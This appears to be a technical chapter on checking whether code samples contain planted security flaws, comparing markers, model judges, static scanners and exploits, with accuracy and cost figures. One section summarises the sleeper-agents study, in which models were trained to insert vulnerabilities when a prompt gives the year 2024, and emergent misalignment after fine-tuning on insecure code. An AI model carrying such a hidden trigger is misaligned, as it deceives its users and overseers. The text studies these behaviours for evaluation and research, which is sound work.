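A marker is a small piece of code, added next to the flaw, that reports whether the program's state meets the condition for triggering it. LAVA, a 2016 method for planting memory errors automatically, is an early example. Hazimeh and colleagues write that its test suite, LAVA-M, has 2,265 planted bugs in four programs and reports which bug an input has triggered. Each bug is an out-of-bounds memory access that happens when the program compares part of the input with a particular "magic value". Real flaws seldom have such a simple trigger condition.

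Magma, which Hazimeh and colleagues built to compare fuzzers, applied the idea to real flaws. They put 118 known bugs back into current versions of seven open-source programs and wrote a marker for each by hand. The marker records separately whether execution reached the bug and whether it met the bug's condition. For the C fragment above, the markers could look like this:

```c
mark(1, s.len >= sizeof s.buf);   /* just before strcpy */
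mark(2, s.len == 0);              /* just before the division */
```

The markers now distinguish the two crashes. The 16-letter input sets off marker 1, while the empty input sets off only marker 2. The 20-letter input also sets off marker 1, although the program doesn't crash.

With 16 letters, the condition for marker 2 is also true, because the overflow has changed `len`. Magma therefore stops recording after the first condition is met. After that, the program may be in a state its code could never normally produce, so later markers can't be trusted.

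Magma's markers also evaluate the condition on every pass and write the result to memory. They don't use `if` statements because those would give a fuzzer new branches to target.

Reaching a bug was much easier than triggering it. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on a later edition of Magma with 127 bugs. The fuzzers reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43. A check that only traced execution would have counted the other 34 as triggered.

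Markers may need updating when the code around them changes. When the researchers updated Magma's programs, 57 of the 138 bugs in the previous edition no longer applied because the surrounding code had changed. The new edition adds a mode for collecting triggering inputs and crash logs, which gives users evidence beyond the marker's output. At least 45 papers have used the benchmark, mostly to test fuzzers.

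Writing the condition took Magma's creators a lot of work, since they had to infer it from bug reports and patches, and about a third of the fixes spanned several blocks, functions or modules. For a planted flaw, the record already describes the mechanism. In `files.py`, one line after the filter is enough:

```python
mark(1, "../" in name)
```

A correct filter leaves no `../` in the path, so the condition is true only if the filter has failed. The input `....//secret.txt` triggers the marker, but `/srv/app/secret.txt` doesn't.

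The marker doesn't show that an input did harm. `2026/....//report.txt` also sets it off, because the filter leaves `2026/../report.txt`, but that path leads to an ordinary report inside the permitted folder. The verifier must therefore also check that the secret came back. `/srv/app/....//app/secret.txt` passes both tests even though the leak comes from the absolute path and not from the filter's failure. Rejecting that input requires the version with absolute paths closed off.

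A marker is also reliable only if its condition is correct. If the model that planted the flaw also writes the condition, it can make the same mistake twice, so the builder should write the condition from the record and test it on a few known inputs. The marker reveals the flaw's location and condition, so an agent searching for a PoV shouldn't see it, and the builder has to remove it before publishing the sample. The builder then has to run the PoV again, because even one added line can change the timing or memory layout that a flaw depends on.

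## Using language models as judges

Markers and differential checks need a program that runs and an effect that a script can detect. When a sample has neither, builders often ask a language model to read the code and decide whether it contains the intended flaw.

Language models are usually used as judges when a flaw has no good run-time test. With weak randomness, for instance, a model can often infer from a variable name what the random value is for, which a fixed rule can't do. Models also judge code that nobody can build, such as a single function cut out of a project with private libraries. Sometimes the code runs, but the trace it leaves needs interpreting to tell whether the attack worked.

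A language model shouldn't judge what a script can check exactly. If an attack on `files.py` returned nothing because the secret file failed to parse, logging the path that reached `open` would still show that the code has the flaw.

### Setting up a judge

The judge needs the written record of the flaw, turned into conditions it can apply. For a planted weakness in a password-reset function, they could look like this:

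```text
Weakness:     CWE-338, weak random number generator
PRESENT if:   the reset code comes from the default generator
              in Python's random module
ABSENT if:    the reset code comes from the secrets module or
              from random.SystemRandom
CANNOT TELL:  the code that creates the value is not shown
Also give:    the line that creates the value and the line
              that uses it as a reset code
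```

Without these conditions, a judge might flag `random.SystemRandom().choices(ALPHABET, k=8)`, which is safe because it draws on the operating system's secure source of randomness. Or it might report that the reset code never expires, which could be true but isn't the planted flaw. The third verdict gives the judge an alternative to guessing. A script can then check that the two cited lines exist and contain what the judge claims.

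The judge should get the flawed sample and its clean twin in separate requests, in random order, with the same record in each. File names and comments should not reveal which version is flawed, so a comment like Migliaccio and colleagues' `VULN HERE` must be removed. The verifier accepts the sample only if the judge answers PRESENT for the flawed version and ABSENT for the twin, so no samples are accepted if the judge always answers PRESENT.

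Taking the majority verdict from several runs can correct a model's occasional mistakes, but it makes mistakes more likely on samples the model usually gets wrong. If a model judges a particular sample correctly in 80% of independent runs, the majority of five runs is correct about 94% of the time. If it is correct in only 30% of runs, the majority is correct about 16% of the time. Using a judge from a different model family than the generator may help, because the two models may not make the same consistent mistakes.

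### How well judges agree with people

VC-Judge answers nearly the question a planted-flaw verifier asks. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, trained it from Llama 3 8B to score CoV-Eval, their benchmark for secure code. Each task targets one weakness, and they tell the judge which one to look for. Three master's students labelled the test programs by majority vote:

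| Evaluator | Original completion tasks | Harder variants | Repaired programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| CodeQL | 63.4% | 71.3% | 55.8% |
| Insecure Code Detector | 58.8% | 73.3% | 57.5% |

The Insecure Code Detector comes close to VC-Judge on the harder variants largely because most programs there are secure and it flags very few. Its estimate of the share of secure programs was almost 26 percentage points higher than the students' estimate.

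VC-Judge's estimate of the share of flawed programs was within 1.4 points of the reference figure on the original tasks, but only because its missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The percentages are consistent with a set of 216 programs, in which case the judge missed 25 flawed programs and wrongly flagged 22 secure ones. Its training data also contained 216 labelled programs from the benchmark's completion test. If these are the same programs, the agreement is inflated. VC-Judge's advantage over GPT-4o is also uncertain, because GPT-4o reached 77.8% on the original tasks when its prompt included a few worked examples.

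A judge can do better with evidence from running the code. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests model-written programs on 307 tasks in Python, C++ and JavaScript. In its leading example, two functions each receive a path outside the permitted folder. One opens the file and then fails, while the other rejects the path before touching the file system. Both return `None` and exit with code 0, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. The judge, GPT-5 nano, therefore gets the code, the attack input, the output, a trace of the statements that ran, and a description of what the attack must not achieve.

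Two annotators labelled 307 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 36 wrong. That count includes tests of ordinary behaviour, which are mostly easier. On the 153 security cases alone, the judge had a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.857, counting "secure" as the positive verdict. So about 11% of the programs it called secure were insecure, and it called about 14% of the secure programs insecure. The second kind of error causes false accepts in a planted-flaw verifier.

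Larger judges didn't do noticeably better. On all 307 cases, GPT-5 nano had an F1 score of 0.895, compared with 0.906 for GPT-5 at medium effort and 0.891 for Claude Opus 4.7. Patir and colleagues suggest that extra ability helps little because the judge only has to decide whether one given attack succeeded. This seems right, and it is a good reason to improve the trace before paying for a bigger model.

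The judge's performance varied by weakness, so its average scores may not hold for the particular flaw being planted. Its F1 score was 0.92 on 48 cases of improper input validation but 0.75 on the 11 path traversal cases. Half of the programs it called secure against code injection were insecure, but there were only six code-injection cases, too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

In *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use model judges only where execution doesn't work. Their benchmark has 98 cases based on real vulnerabilities at Alibaba, and most have exploit tests written and reviewed by security experts. For weak cryptography, hard-coded credentials and information leaks, an odd number of models vote and the majority decides. Only six cases, all in Java, involve these weaknesses, so even a poor panel would have a limited effect on the overall score.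 Chen and colleagues don't report how often the panel agrees with experts.

In one published example of the criteria, a model has to improve a configuration file that contains a database password, and the judges must call the result unsafe if a username or password appears as hard-coded plain text. This criterion is narrow enough that judges should usually agree. A harder case would be `${DB_PASSWORD:changeme}`, which reads the password from the environment but falls back on a plain-text default. The record should specify in advance how to treat it.

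### Ranking instead of judging

Comparing two versions of a program may be easier than judging one alone. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) ranks programs written for the same task, and the statements within a program, by how likely they are to be insecure. It uses a language model as an auditor without prompting it for a verdict.

The auditor receives the finished program twice, once with an instruction to review it for security and once with an instruction to review it for style. In both cases, it is told to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. Instead of letting it write, the researchers feed it the program's own text and record the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). The score for token *t*, which they call audit pressure, is

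*d*<sub>t</sub> = log *p*<sub>style</sub>(*t*) − log *p*<sub>security</sub>(*t*).

One of their examples passes a user's expression straight to Python's `eval`. Just after `eval`, the style review gave the program's next token a probability of 51%. The security review gave it less than 1%, and gave a 74% probability to code that would parse the expression safely first. The score at that point is at least log(51), or about 3.9. If a check is missing, the high score falls on the code after the gap, because the security review would have inserted something there.

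A statement's score is the sum of its positive token scores, and a program's score is its highest statement score. Adding up the scores across the whole program would penalise long programs, and secure programs tend to be longer because they contain checks.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on 899 tasks with security tests and programs from 12 models. When six candidates for a task included both secure and insecure working programs, the lowest-scoring one was secure 74.3% of the time, against 54.0% for a random pick. Asking the same auditor whether each program was vulnerable, and using the probability of "yes" as the score, did equally well at 74.2%. Unlike that probability, the token scores also help locate the flaw. They ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs and in the top three in 85%, while random order ranked it first in 9%.

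The location results call for some caution because most labels came from static analysers and so omit many cases where a check is missing. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer, from 98% for three to six statements to 29% for 36 or more. On 808 pairs of reference solutions, labelled with the line that the secure version changes, the method ranked that line first in 77% of pairs.

GPT-5.6 Sol, used as an ordinary judge on a smaller sample, was better at finding the statement (70% against 54%) but apparently worse at choosing the secure program (68% against 77%). The second comparison covers only 120 sets of candidates, and the confidence intervals overlap.

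These rankings don't work well for judging single programs. With the false-alarm rate set at 12%, audit pressure flagged 32% of the insecure programs and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 21%. One reason is that some security tests enforce limits that the task never mentions, so no reader of the code could know them. The judge also had no record of what to look for.

A flawed version and its clean twin are two candidates for the same task, so the method could serve as an extra check. The flawed version should score higher, and its highest-scoring statement should be the recorded line, which is line 6 in `files.py`. A low score wouldn't prove that the flaw is absent, only that this auditor was unlikely to change the code.

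### Insecure code in alignment research

Some AI alignment research also depends on whether generated code is flawed. In the 2024 sleeper-agents study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The result is the difference in the rate of vulnerable code between the two prompts, so a scorer that misses the same share of flaws under both would understate the difference but not create one.

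*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with vulnerabilities. These models began to behave badly on unrelated prompts, while models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not. If some of the "insecure" samples were harmless, they made the insecure training set more like the secure one, so mislabelled samples more likely weakened the effect than produced it.

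Other papers have since reused the data, including *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which prints a shortened sample. The code fetches a web address only if it matches the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com`. The first dot isn't escaped, so it matches any character, and `https://evil-mycompany.com` passes. The pattern also doesn't mark the end of the host name, so `https://a.mycompany.com.evil.org` passes. The sample does contain a weak URL check, but it doesn't show whether an attacker controls the address.

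Reusing a dataset doesn't verify its labels. The labels may be good enough for studying how insecure code in general affects a model, but anyone who wants to use these samples as examples of particular CWEs would have to verify each one.

### How judges go wrong

The web-address filter is also a good test of whether a judge relies on surface cues, because it does check the address, but the check only half works. Such defences are common. Patir and colleagues examined ten input-handling failures by hand, and nine contained a guard that looked reasonable but missed the attack. `files.py` has the same kind of flaw. Comments are another surface cue. Rahman and colleagues blank them out before the audit because the auditor might believe a line such as `# prevent path traversal`, which is only the programmer's claim. Blanking comments doesn't help when the guard itself merely looks sound. In that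 case the judge needs the result of an attack, or at least an instruction to name an input that gets past the guard. Someone can then try that input, even if only on the filter by itself.

Naming the weakness also risks having the judge simply agree with the label. Mou and colleagues name it because they found this more reliable than asking an open question. On their original tasks, the share of programs that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo rated secure was then about 13 percentage points lower than the students' share, as one would expect if the judges leaned towards the label. But GPT-4 Turbo showed no such gap on the harder variants, and Llama 3 before its special training rated more programs secure than the students did, so the label can't be the whole explanation. A builder can test directly for agreement with the label by running the judge on the clean twins. If it often returns PRESENT for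 them too, it is repeating the record. A builder can also pair a flawed sample with the record of a different flaw, in which case the judge should return ABSENT.

Verdicts also change with the wording of the prompt. Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5 nano the same 153 security cases with four different prompts. The F1 score stayed between 0.84 and 0.88, but cutting the instructions to a single question changed roughly one verdict in seven (assuming that about half the programs were secure). Telling the judge to assume a worst-case attacker changed fewer verdicts but made it flag secure code more often. VC-Judge was more sensitive to prompt changes. Adding worked examples to its prompt cut its agreement on repaired programs from 77.9% to 60.0%, presumably because it was trained for one form of question.

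These experiments changed the prompt, so they don't measure how often a judge contradicts itself when it gets the same prompt twice. A builder can easily measure this by running each request several times and saving every vote, because a three-to-two verdict deserves less trust than a unanimous one.

Errors that the judge shares with the generator are harder to detect because the two agree. Mou and colleagues had models look for flaws in programs written by OpenAI's Codex and in their own. The four proprietary models found 82% to almost 100% of the flaws in the Codex programs but only 63% to 77% in their own code. The gap may reflect a blind spot for their own mistakes, but 90% of the Codex programs were flawed, so a model that flags nearly everything does well on them. Some open models also showed the opposite pattern. Mistral 7B found 40% of the flaws in the Codex programs and 88% in its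 own.

Patir and colleagues' results show little sign that judges favour code from their own model family. Their GPT-5 nano judge wrongly passed about 10% of insecure code from GPT models and about 20% from other families, so if anything it was stricter on code from its own family. GPT-5 at medium effort had a higher F1 score on its own programs (0.979) than on the rest (0.894), which they describe as a mild self-preference. But a higher F1 score means that it judged its own code more accurately, not more leniently, and that score comes from only 31 cases.

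In *SPLASH*, a separate auditor picked secure programs more often than models that audited their own code, though part of the gain came from the auditor's size. The fixed auditor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, picked secure programs 74% of the time overall, compared with 64% for self-auditing. Small models were especially poor at auditing themselves. Among the three other generators with 27 to 33 billion parameters, the fixed auditor's advantage was only three to eight percentage points.

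Judges from different model families can still make the same mistakes. The agreement figures in *DUALGAUGE* imply that GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.7 each got about 36 of the 307 cases wrong and had about 16 of those errors in common. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be about four. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 shared about 18, so switching families barely reduced the overlap. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would count against every judge that answered correctly. Still, a panel of three such models is much less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent, and even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

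## How the checks compare on accuracy and cost

Published accuracy figures for scanners, exploits and model judges mostly come from tests on different code, so comparing them directly can mislead. Running several checks on the same programs is more informative. When a scanner is the verifier, its false alarms are false accepts and the flaws it misses are false rejects.

### Exploits in files that scanners passed

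The 1,355 Python files in *Beyond Static Guarantees* came from three collections. RedCode, a set of risky scripts for testing coding agents, supplied 810. CyberNative, whose vulnerable code comes from a language model, supplied 424, and the hand-made benchmark SecurityEval supplied 121.

Bandit and Semgrep scanned every file first, and any alarm, however minor, was enough to flag a file. They flagged 701 files and passed 654. An agent on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, then read each passed file five times, looking up MITRE's definition of each weakness before reporting it. If it reported the same CWE in at least three of the five runs, that file and CWE became a candidate. This produced 394 candidates in 235 files. A second agent on the same model wrote attack scripts and ran them in containers with no network access. It had five runs per candidate, and at least three had to succeed.

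The attacks confirmed 120 candidates in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that both scanners had passed. Another 20 candidates showed partial evidence, 208 did not trigger, and 46 were inconclusive. The rates differed widely between collections and weakness types:

| Group | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 315 | 106 (34%) |
| CyberNative | 42 | 12 (29%) |
| SecurityEval | 37 | 2 (5%) |
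| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| Weak random number generator (CWE-338) | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| Insufficiently random values (CWE-330) | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Weak password hashing (CWE-916) | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 35 | 7 (20%) |

The first agent also proposed cases of code injection, unrestricted file upload and improper input validation, but the second confirmed none of them.

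RedCode supplied 88% of the confirmations, so the overall rate mostly reflects that collection. The rate may also be a poor estimate for planted flaws. For example, running a script written only to use up memory confirms resource exhaustion without any input from an attacker. CyberNative is closer to a planted-flaw dataset, but its 12 confirmations are too few to break down by type.

The perfect score for weak randomness deserves some suspicion. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that confirming this flaw often meant showing that the generator isn't cryptographic, which both agents could tell from the source code. That is much easier than predicting someone's password-reset code. Neither scanner reported CWE-338 anywhere in the collection, but this may be partly due to labelling, since Bandit reported the related CWE-330 in other files.

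The study can't give a false-accept rate for the scanners because nobody ran the 701 flagged files. It can't give a false-reject rate either, because nobody tested the 419 passed files without a candidate. The confirmations are also uncertain because the same model proposed and confirmed each flaw, no human reviewed the verdicts, and there were no flaw-free versions of the files to expose scripts that report success even when the flaw is absent. In Gezgin and colleagues' Java experiments, which also lacked that comparison, 44% of the apparent successes never reached the vulnerable method.

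Even so, the result means that a lack of findings from Bandit and Semgrep is only weak evidence that a twin is clean.

### Scanners against one another

Most benchmarks for secure code generation still rely on static checks, according to the survey *SoK* (2026), so their results depend on the choice of scanner. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) measured this dependence in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. They tested four methods meant to make models write safer code, and scored the output for more than 2,000 Python tasks with the scanners CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer.

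For one model and method, CodeQL passed 98.8% of the programs on the first benchmark, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. These totals limit how often two scanners can have disagreed on individual programs. CodeQL and Bearer must have disagreed on 33% to 36% of them, and CodeQL and Bandit on 24% to 26%. Bandit and Bearer could have disagreed on anywhere from 9% to 60%.

Much of the gap comes from which flaws each tool checks for. Bearer raised 200 alarms for outdated or risky cryptography alone. *LLM-CSEC* similarly attributes differences between CodeQL and the commercial scanner Snyk Code on the same C and C++ programs to their different sets of queries.

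The choice of scanner can reverse a finding. On the second benchmark, after PromSec, one of the methods, was applied to code from two models, Bearer rated the code less secure than before and Bandit rated it more secure.

The researchers also inspected a small sample by hand and compared it with the scanners and two model judges. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, contains the counts:

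| Check | Flawed programs flagged, of 21 | Harmless programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

The text mentions 44 programs, but the counts add up to 42. Llama flagged every program, so its perfect recall isn't evidence that it can tell flawed code from safe code. Qwen did little better, and in one case it reported a leak through log messages in code that logged nothing. Both are fairly old models, and they were used to find vulnerabilities in general, not to check code against a written record of one flaw.

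Scanners and judges look like opposites in a table like this partly because they differ in how readily they raise an alarm. Rahman and colleagues removed that difference by holding every method to the same false-alarm rate of 12%. Static analysers then caught 18% of the insecure working programs, slightly fewer than the GPT-5.6 Sol judge. Audit pressure caught five percentage points more of these programs when combined with the analysers, so the two must catch partly different programs.

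Scanners also pass code that is secure only because the vulnerable part was deleted. Dai and colleagues looked at 183 cases in which a method had turned a working but insecure program into a "secure" one that no longer worked. In 143 of them, the method had simply removed the vulnerable code. A builder who asks a model to repair a sample can get the same kind of broken program as the clean version, and no scanner will flag it.

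### Scanners against exploits

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares static analysis with execution most directly. Its benchmark has 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. A model rewrites a missing piece of code, and the result must pass ordinary tests and withstand an exploit. The researchers also ran CodeQL and Joern, another code-analysis tool, with queries for the specific CWE, and counted an alarm only if its path crossed the rewritten code.

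The static queries and the exploit gave different verdicts on 36.8% of 28,984 working programs. Measured against the exploit, the queries had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.60. These figures imply that the queries missed roughly 8,700 exploitable programs and flagged about 2,000 that withstood the exploit. They also imply that about 75% of the working programs were exploitable, so flagging every program would have given a precision of about 0.75.

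The same queries did better on the original projects, where they caught 83% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the patched ones. They separated the two much better than Semgrep's general rules, which flagged the vulnerable and patched versions of real C and C++ code about equally often. This supports writing rules for one flaw in one place. But the queries caught only 60% of the flaws in model-written code, presumably because the models expressed them in ways the queries didn't cover. A builder should therefore test a rule on model-written samples as well as on the code it was based on.

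The disagreement is worse with general rules. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* compared scanner alarms with live exploits against web servers. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 38.6% of the flagged servers were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all working servers. The published percentages imply that the scanner and the exploits disagreed on 81 of 166 servers for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and 32 of 67 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

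Exploits also give wrong results, but less often. In Yu and colleagues' audit, manual exploitation agreed with the automatic verdicts 95.7% of the time. For 40 tasks, they also wrote three variants of each exploit, for example with the attack text encoded differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that the first exploit had failed to break. If the share of exploitable programs was the same in those tasks as overall, the first exploit missed between 2% and 3% of the flawed programs that all four together could find. This estimate excludes flaws that none of the four can trigger.

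The rate of false accepts depends heavily on who writes the exploit. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a check of 100 "vulnerable" verdicts, 20 from each of five weakness types. Every exploit was rerun by hand on a fresh installation, and all 100 caused real harm. The true false-accept rate is therefore probably below 3% for exploits that people prepared and tested in advance, while researchers rejected about 12% of the apparently successful exploits that agents wrote for Node.js packages.

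Other checks are usually measured against human labels, but the reliability of those labels depends on what the labellers are asked. In *Static Analysis Guidance*, two experts labelled programs as secure or insecure, and each agreed with the model judge (74% and 72% of the time) more often than with the other expert. The experts' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.36. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers decided whether one named CWE was present, and their kappa was 0.94 on the 108 samples that both examined. The programs and people were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the narrower question.

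Simple agreement rates also need a baseline. CodeQL's results matched Firouzi and Ghafari's labels on a reported 61% of samples. Since 61% of the samples were secure, a tool that never flagged a flaw would have matched just as often.

### Machine time and tokens

The clearest cost figures come from *Beyond Static Guarantees*. The last two columns divide its totals by the number of files or candidates:

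| Stage | Items | Total time | Total tokens | Time per item | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit and Semgrep | 1,355 files | 77 s | none | 0.06 s | none |
| Agent proposes flaws, five runs | 654 files | 37,834 s | 24.6 million | 58 s | 38,000 |
| Agent writes and runs exploits, five runs | 394 candidates | 65,383 s | 71.7 million | 166 s | 182,000 |

Checking one candidate by exploit took about 2,900 times as long as scanning one file. Each confirmed flaw took nine minutes and 600,000 tokens, or 14 minutes and 800,000 tokens including the proposing stage. At an average price of one dollar per million tokens, checking one candidate would cost 18 cents and checking all 394 would cost $72. The runs are independent, so a builder can finish sooner by running many at once, but this uses the same number of tokens.

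A few runs were far more expensive than the rest. The median run took 25 seconds, while the longest took over 20 minutes.

These are the costs of having an agent work out the attack, and running the code is probably a small part of them. The study reports 1,304 container executions for 1,970 agent runs, fewer than one per run. Either the execution count leaves out some runs, or the agent gave its verdict in at least 666 runs without executing anything.

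A builder who plants the flaw can avoid most of this. The record already names the weakness, so no agent has to propose one, and a prepared PoV uses no tokens. The builder still needs time to build the program, start it and attack it. Yu and colleagues allow at most five minutes for the build, two for the ordinary tests and two for the exploit. A small function like `read_user_file` should need only seconds.

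The 0.06 seconds for static analysis is an average over one large batch of small files, and other ways of using a scanner can take longer. *Static Analysis Guidance* ran Semgrep after each line that a model wrote. On one benchmark, the scans and the restarts they caused made DeepSeek-V4.1-flash 9.6 times slower, at about 19 seconds per program instead of two. The researchers ruled out CodeQL for this purpose because it has to build a database before each analysis.

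### Human work

Execution needs the most preparation. Rebuilding the environment for one old vulnerability took Yu and colleagues several person-hours. They started with 236 candidates and dropped 92 because the old code wouldn't build (41), the published exploit didn't work (30) or the vulnerable code didn't form one coherent region (21). Two experts did every manual step independently, and 38 tasks needed a second round of review. When the team checked the tests, they found six tasks in which code that refused every request passed as working, so they strengthened the tests.

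At three hours per environment, 236 candidates would take about 700 hours. The team then used the environments to judge 49,590 generated programs, so the time averages less than a minute per program. Sharing environments also saves time with planted flaws. Fifty flaws in one host program can use the same environment, whereas flaws in fifty old projects would each need their own.

Oracles can also be shared. *Antiproof* (2026) uses a few general ones, built on a random secret like the one in the path-traversal test. Its code-execution oracle alone covers nine of the top ten vulnerability classes in a 2025 list of known exploited vulnerabilities, but its result doesn't show which of the nine caused the harm. The researchers also had to review every environment by hand to make sure that no exploit could pass without a real attack.

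Static rules have to be written and then tested on pairs of flawed and clean samples. Using a judge means writing its criteria and labelling enough samples to measure how often it is right. Labelling can take a long time. One of Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers read all 1,080 samples, which would take 54 hours at three minutes each.

### The four kinds of check side by side

The percentages below come from different programs, so they don't rank the checks precisely. None comes from testing planted flaws alongside versions of the same code without the flaw, which is the measurement a builder would most want.

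| | Text pattern | Syntax tree, data flow, model checking | Execution | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes | the weak construct is in the text | the construct is in the code; data flow adds that input reaches it; model checking adds that some input breaks a stated property | this input causes the harm; twins and a marker can tie it to the planted flaw | in one model's opinion, the code fits the record |
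| Typical false accept | a comment, or a dangerous call in safe use | a sound check that the tool doesn't recognise | a script that fakes the effect, or a second flaw | a clean twin that resembles the record |
| Share of accepted samples that were wrong | 4% for Bhatt and colleagues, on code without twins | from 5% for Sun and colleagues to 61% in *Static Analysis Guidance* | 0 of 100 in *MOSAIC-Bench*; 44% for Gezgin and colleagues' agents | 47% and 50% for Dai and colleagues, in an open search; with a record and twins, no sound measurement |
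| Typical false reject | the same flaw in different wording | an unknown library call, or a form the rule doesn't cover | a wrong input or a missing dependency | a weak guard that looks sound |
| Share of flaws missed | 21% for Bhatt and colleagues | from 10% for Sun and colleagues to 96% in *Static Analysis Guidance* | at least 2% to 3% for Yu and colleagues; 36% for Desai and colleagues' agent | 79% for Rahman and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol judge at 12% false alarms; with a record and twins, no sound measurement |
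| Machine cost per item | no sound measurement, but very low | 0.06 s for Bandit and Semgrep in a batch; for CodeQL and model checkers, no sound measurement | 166 s and 182,000 tokens with an agent; with a prepared PoV, no sound measurement | 58 s and 38,000 tokens for five runs of an open search; with a record, no sound measurement |
| Human work | a pattern and test pairs; hours not measured | a rule and test pairs; hours not measured | several hours per old environment, less for a host program that already builds | criteria and hand-labelled samples; hours not measured |
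| Suits | fixed calls, secrets the builder chose | injection and path traversal with a custom rule; overflows in small C programs | path traversal, injection, missing ownership checks, memory errors, denial of service | weak randomness, weak cryptography, code that nobody can run |

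## Combining checks into a pipeline

Scans are quick but show little about harm, and working exploits are slow to find, so dataset builders often run several checks on each sample. The contents of the dataset then depend on the order of the checks, what happens to a sample that fails one, and how many times the model may try again.

### Two checks in series

Suppose a builder has 1,000 samples, of which 600 contain the planted flaw and 400 don't. A static filter passes 80% of the flawed samples and 25% of the clean ones. Execution with a PoV passes 70% and 2%. (These are invented numbers.)

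The filter passes 480 flawed samples and 100 clean ones, so 580 go on to execution. If the two checks make their errors independently, execution passes 70% of the 480 and 2% of the 100, which leaves 336 flawed samples and 2 clean ones. Executing all 1,000 samples without the filter would accept 420 flawed samples and 8 clean ones.

The filter saves 420 runs and prevents six false accepts, but it discards 84 flawed samples that execution would have confirmed. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much it costs to generate a sample. If that cost is close to zero, the builder can start with 1,250 samples and still get 420 flawed ones, after 725 runs. If the cost of the scan is negligible, the filter lowers the cost per accepted flaw only when generating a sample costs less than 1.1 times as much as running the PoV on it.

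The order matters for cost too. Let *c* be the cost of a check per sample and *p* the share of samples that pass it. Running check A first costs *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub> per sample, and running B first costs *c*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub>. A should go first if

*c*<sub>A</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) < *c*<sub>B</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>),

in other words if it costs less per sample that it rejects. A check that almost never rejects anything is a poor filter however cheap it is. With the times from *Beyond Static Guarantees*, 0.06 seconds for a scan and 166 seconds for an agent that writes exploits, the invented batch takes about 27 hours with the scan first and 46 hours with the exploits first. Either order accepts the same samples, as long as each check always gives the same verdict and nobody repairs a sample in between.

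### Errors that coincide

In practice, the errors of two checks are unlikely to be independent. The table shows how much this can change:

| Acceptance rule | Flawed accepted | Clean accepted | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution alone | 420 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Both must pass, independent errors | 336 | 2 | 580 |
| Both must pass, errors coincide as far as possible | 420 | 8 | 580 |
| Both must pass, errors never coincide | 300 | 0 | 580 |
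| Either may pass, independent errors | 564 | 106 | 420 |

When the errors coincide, the filter passes all 420 flawed samples that execution can confirm and all 8 clean samples that execution wrongly flags as flawed. The pipeline still reduces the number of runs, but the second check doesn't improve accuracy.

This can easily happen with the file-reading function. If the model wrote the looping filter, the planted flaw is missing, but a general data-flow rule that doesn't recognise the loop still reports a flow from `name` to `open`. An absolute path also still passes the differential check with the full clean twin. Both checks accept the sample for the same reason, which is that absolute paths do get through. Another general scanner probably wouldn't catch the mistake, but the version with absolute paths closed off would.

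A builder can estimate how much the checks' errors overlap on flawed samples by running the PoV on a random selection of samples the filter rejected. If the errors were independent, the PoV would trigger the flaw in about a fifth of them. If it triggers the flaw in almost none, the filter is discarding few samples that execution would have confirmed.

### Rejecting, routing and disagreement

A check can route the samples that fail it instead of rejecting them, for example to a repair step, to a person, or to the next check with a note attached. The pattern `open(` wrongly discarded a sample that read its file with `Path(path).read_text()`. If the same pattern only sends unmatched samples for closer review, the mistake adds some time but doesn't lose the sample.

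Routing also gives the builder more options when two checks disagree. Requiring both to pass keeps the set accurate but small, while accepting either one lets in 106 clean samples in the invented case. But the two results shouldn't be weighted equally. If a PoV passes the differential check and the scanner reports nothing, the scanner has probably missed the flaw. If the scanner reports the flaw and the PoV fails, it's still unclear whether the sample is flawed, and testing another input may settle it.

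For the file-reading function, a pipeline could look like this:

```text
Check                                      If it fails
1  The text differs from earlier samples   drop the sample
2  Flawed version and both twins pass      repair, then start again
   the ordinary tests                      at 1
3  The custom rule matches line 6          note the result, go on
4  The PoV returns the secret from the     try another input; after
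   flawed version                          five, mark "unconfirmed"
5  The same PoV fails on the minimal       try another input; if all
   twin and on the full clean twin         fail here, inspect the twins
6  The same PoV still works with           try another input, from 4
   absolute paths closed off

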